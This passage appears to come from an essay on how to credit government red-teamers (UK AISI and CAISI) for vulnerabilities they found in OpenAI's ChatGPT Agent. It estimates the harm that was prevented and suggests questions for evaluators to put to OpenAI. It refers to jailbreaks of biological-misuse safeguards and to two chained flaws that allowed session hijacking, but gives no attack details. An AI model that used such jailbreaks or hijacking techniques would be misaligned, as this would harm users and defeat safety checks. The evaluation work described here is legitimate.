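Testers without the special access would have been less likely to find the same weaknesses, which raises UK AISI's credit for finding them. Attackers would also have been less likely to find them, which lowers the harm that the repairs prevented.

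Comparing a list of the weaknesses UK AISI reported with a list of those everyone else reported would settle much of this. Suppose UK AISI reported 15, everyone else reported 20, and six appear on both lists. Then only UK AISI found the other nine on its list. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses nobody found. If the groups searched independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, there were about 15 × 20 ÷ 6, or 50, in total, and nobody found 21 of them. Some weaknesses are harder to find than others, so the true number would probably be higher.

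### What each piece of evidence is worth

For CAISI, the best evidence that its report prompted the repair is the timing. These percentages are invented, and the rival explanation is that OpenAI was already repairing the flaws or had heard about them from someone else:

| Evidence | Chance if CAISI's report prompted the repair | Chance if it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair came within one business day of the report | 60% | 5% | 12 |
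| OpenAI publicly credits CAISI | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

Multiplying even odds by the two ratios gives 18 to 1, or about 95%. The timing is close to a smoking gun, but the public credit is a straw in the wind because OpenAI would probably have thanked a government partner anyway. Both facts come from the same OpenAI post, so an evaluator should check the dates of the report and the repair. If the chance of coincidental timing were 15% instead of 5%, confidence would fall to 86%.

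The system card's omission of the two flaws is not evidence either way. OpenAI published the card at launch, before CAISI tested the released product, and deliberately left out the details of hijacking attacks.

The strongest evidence for UK AISI's contribution is that OpenAI used a set of UK AISI's jailbreaks to improve and measure the system that monitors conversations. This is very good evidence, because that test set could not have existed in the same form without UK AISI. But OpenAI could have built a test set from other people's attacks, so the monitoring might have been just as good at launch without those particular jailbreaks. OpenAI also built custom versions of its system in response to UK AISI's results, which suggests it took them seriously.

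OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's opinion, the safeguards became substantially stronger "over the course of the collaboration". This opinion deserves much less weight, because both organisations gain from saying so and the quoted phrase also covers improvements that came from everyone else's testing. Beaumont's count of dozens of vulnerabilities adds little, because it also comes from UK AISI and doesn't separate OpenAI's from Anthropic's.

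The testers' experience is better evidence. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to beat the system, even though they had spent months learning how it worked. If the safeguards had stayed the same, the work should have become easier with practice.

When OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had patched all seven attacks, it had not yet given UK AISI the updated system for further testing. The September account describes more testing and better safeguards but does not report results from retesting those seven attacks, so an evaluator should follow this up.

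### Questions for OpenAI

An evaluator could put these questions to the engineers who made the repairs, preferably before talking to whoever wrote the September post:

1. On launch day, what security work on ChatGPT Agent had you scheduled, and for when?
2. When did each of the two flaws first enter your records, and who entered it?
3. Has anyone else ever reported either flaw, even as something harmless?
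4. Would repairing only one of them have stopped the attack?
5. Do your logs show anyone trying the attack before the repair?
6. For every weakness in the biological safeguards that you repaired between May and August, who reported it, how serious was it, and when did you repair it?
7. Which of those weaknesses would have been in the product at launch if UK AISI had not tested it, or would you have delayed the launch?
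8. If CAISI had never tested the released product, when would you have found the two flaws?

The first question follows Crowe's suggestion to Britain's auditors that, where there is no comparison group, they could roughly measure an audit's impact by the actions that were not already under way when it began. The answer to the question about records could defeat CAISI's claim, because an entry from before CAISI's report would mean that OpenAI already knew. The list of repaired weaknesses would provide the overlap that UK AISI's claim lacks.

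OpenAI may reasonably refuse to release some of this, since a list of serious weaknesses could help attackers. An evaluator with security clearance could read the records and publish only the counts.

### What experts would have to estimate

OpenAI's engineers can't say what criminals would have done, so the rest of CAISI's claim needs a panel. The expected loss that CAISI prevented is:

chance that its report caused the repair × chance of no other timely repair × chance of an attack × loss from the attack

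The "chance of an attack" is the chance that somebody would have used the flaws successfully if they had not been fixed. CAISI's method worked only half the time, but panellists should not halve the chance for that reason, because an attacker can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Panellists should include the success rate in their estimate of the loss instead, because it affects how many users the attacker would reach.

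With invented figures, the lowest inputs give 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $9,500. The highest give 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.3 × $50 million, or $8.55 million. The top of the range is 900 times the bottom:

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low | Spread left if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report caused the repair | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 900-fold |
| No other timely repair | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 300-fold |
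| Attack | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 | 150-fold |
| Loss | $1 million | $50 million | 50 | 18-fold |

Most of the spread in the estimate comes from uncertainty about the size of the loss. Even if evaluators knew exactly who else would have found the flaws, a 300-fold range would remain. They are naturally drawn to that question because there is research on it and people to interview, but CAISI would learn more by asking banks and fraud investigators how much a hijacked session costs its victim, and asking OpenAI how many people were using the agent while logged in to something valuable.

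The range for "no other timely repair" is also debatable. It is based on the assumption that a new and heavily tested product gets repaired faster than the older research suggests, through another report or a redesign that happens to fix the flaw. Someone who trusts Ablon and Bogart's yearly rate would use 0.94 instead of 0.6, which raises the top of the dollar range to $13.4 million.

Multiplying all the lowest values, and all the highest, ignores a connection between two of the inputs. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome and Firefox, notes that the value of a report depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts could find and patch it. A flaw that is easy for attackers to find is usually easy for other testers to find too. So a high chance of attack (0.3) should be paired with a low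 chance that nobody else repairs the flaw (0.2), and a low chance of attack (0.05) with a high chance that nobody else does (0.6). Those pairs give a range of $28,500 to $2.85 million, a 100-fold spread instead of a 900-fold one.

Even that range is too wide for many decisions. If the test had cost CAISI $300,000, these figures would not show whether its benefits exceeded its cost.

UK AISI's panel would have a harder job, because it would have to estimate the chance that a malicious user without special access would have found one of the weaknesses, the chance that OpenAI would have banned that user too late, how much the model's help would have raised the chance of a successful attack, and how many people the attack would have killed. Suppose the experts' answers implied that the repairs lowered the yearly chance of an epidemic killing 100,000 people by between one in a billion and one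 in a million. The expected deaths prevented would then be between 0.0001 and 0.1 a year. UK AISI would do better to publish no figure than the middle of that range.

### Applying the audit office's rates

Under the National Audit Office's wording, CAISI could probably claim 100%, the rate for work that led a body to act when it otherwise would not have. OpenAI described the flaws as new, and nothing suggests that it was about to repair them. But the 100% rate replaces the first two inputs in the calculation, which together come to between 19% and 57%, and so raises CAISI's range to between $50,000 and $15 million. The 50% rate, which gives $25,000 to $7.5 million, is closer to the invented figures, even though its wording fits the facts less well. This is because the office's rate depends on whether the audited body would have acted, and leaves out the chance that a third party would soon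 have told it to.

A careful auditor would not enter any of these sums in the accounts. For Britain's energy schemes, the office could use a fraud rate from similar schemes, but no comparable rate exists for hijacked AI agents.

The rate for UK AISI depends on how broadly it words its claim. If it claims credit for making OpenAI's biological safeguards stronger, 25% fits best, because it added momentum to work OpenAI was already doing. If it claims credit only for the repair of the seven jailbreaks, it could justify 100% for each one that nobody else had reported. Neither rate can be turned into a usable figure, because OpenAI hasn't published a measure of the total improvement or a list of who found what, which a Shapley value would also require.

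### Two credit statements

CAISI could publish the following, with a panel's estimates in place of the invented percentages and dollar figures:

After OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, CAISI found two flaws that a skilled attacker could have used together to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and CAISI is about 95% confident that its report prompted the fix. If CAISI had not tested the product and OpenAI's other testing had continued, there would have been a 20% to 60% chance that nobody fixed the flaws in time. CAISI knows of no attack that used them. It estimates that its work prevented an expected loss of between $9,500 and $8.55 million, a range that is wide mainly because nobody knows what an attack would have cost. OpenAI supplied the account of the fix, and no outsider has checked its records.

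UK AISI's statement should be more confident about its contribution and should leave out any estimate of harm:

Between May and August 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI patched seven universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, and used some of UK AISI's jailbreaks to improve and measure its monitoring. UK AISI is therefore highly confident that it contributed to stronger safeguards. OpenAI was already improving them and drew on more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so UK AISI claims only to have reinforced that work. It does not know how many of these weaknesses other testers also found. Its testers had access that attackers lack, so some weaknesses might never have led to harm. UK AISI has no reliable estimate of how many attacks or deaths the fixes prevented.
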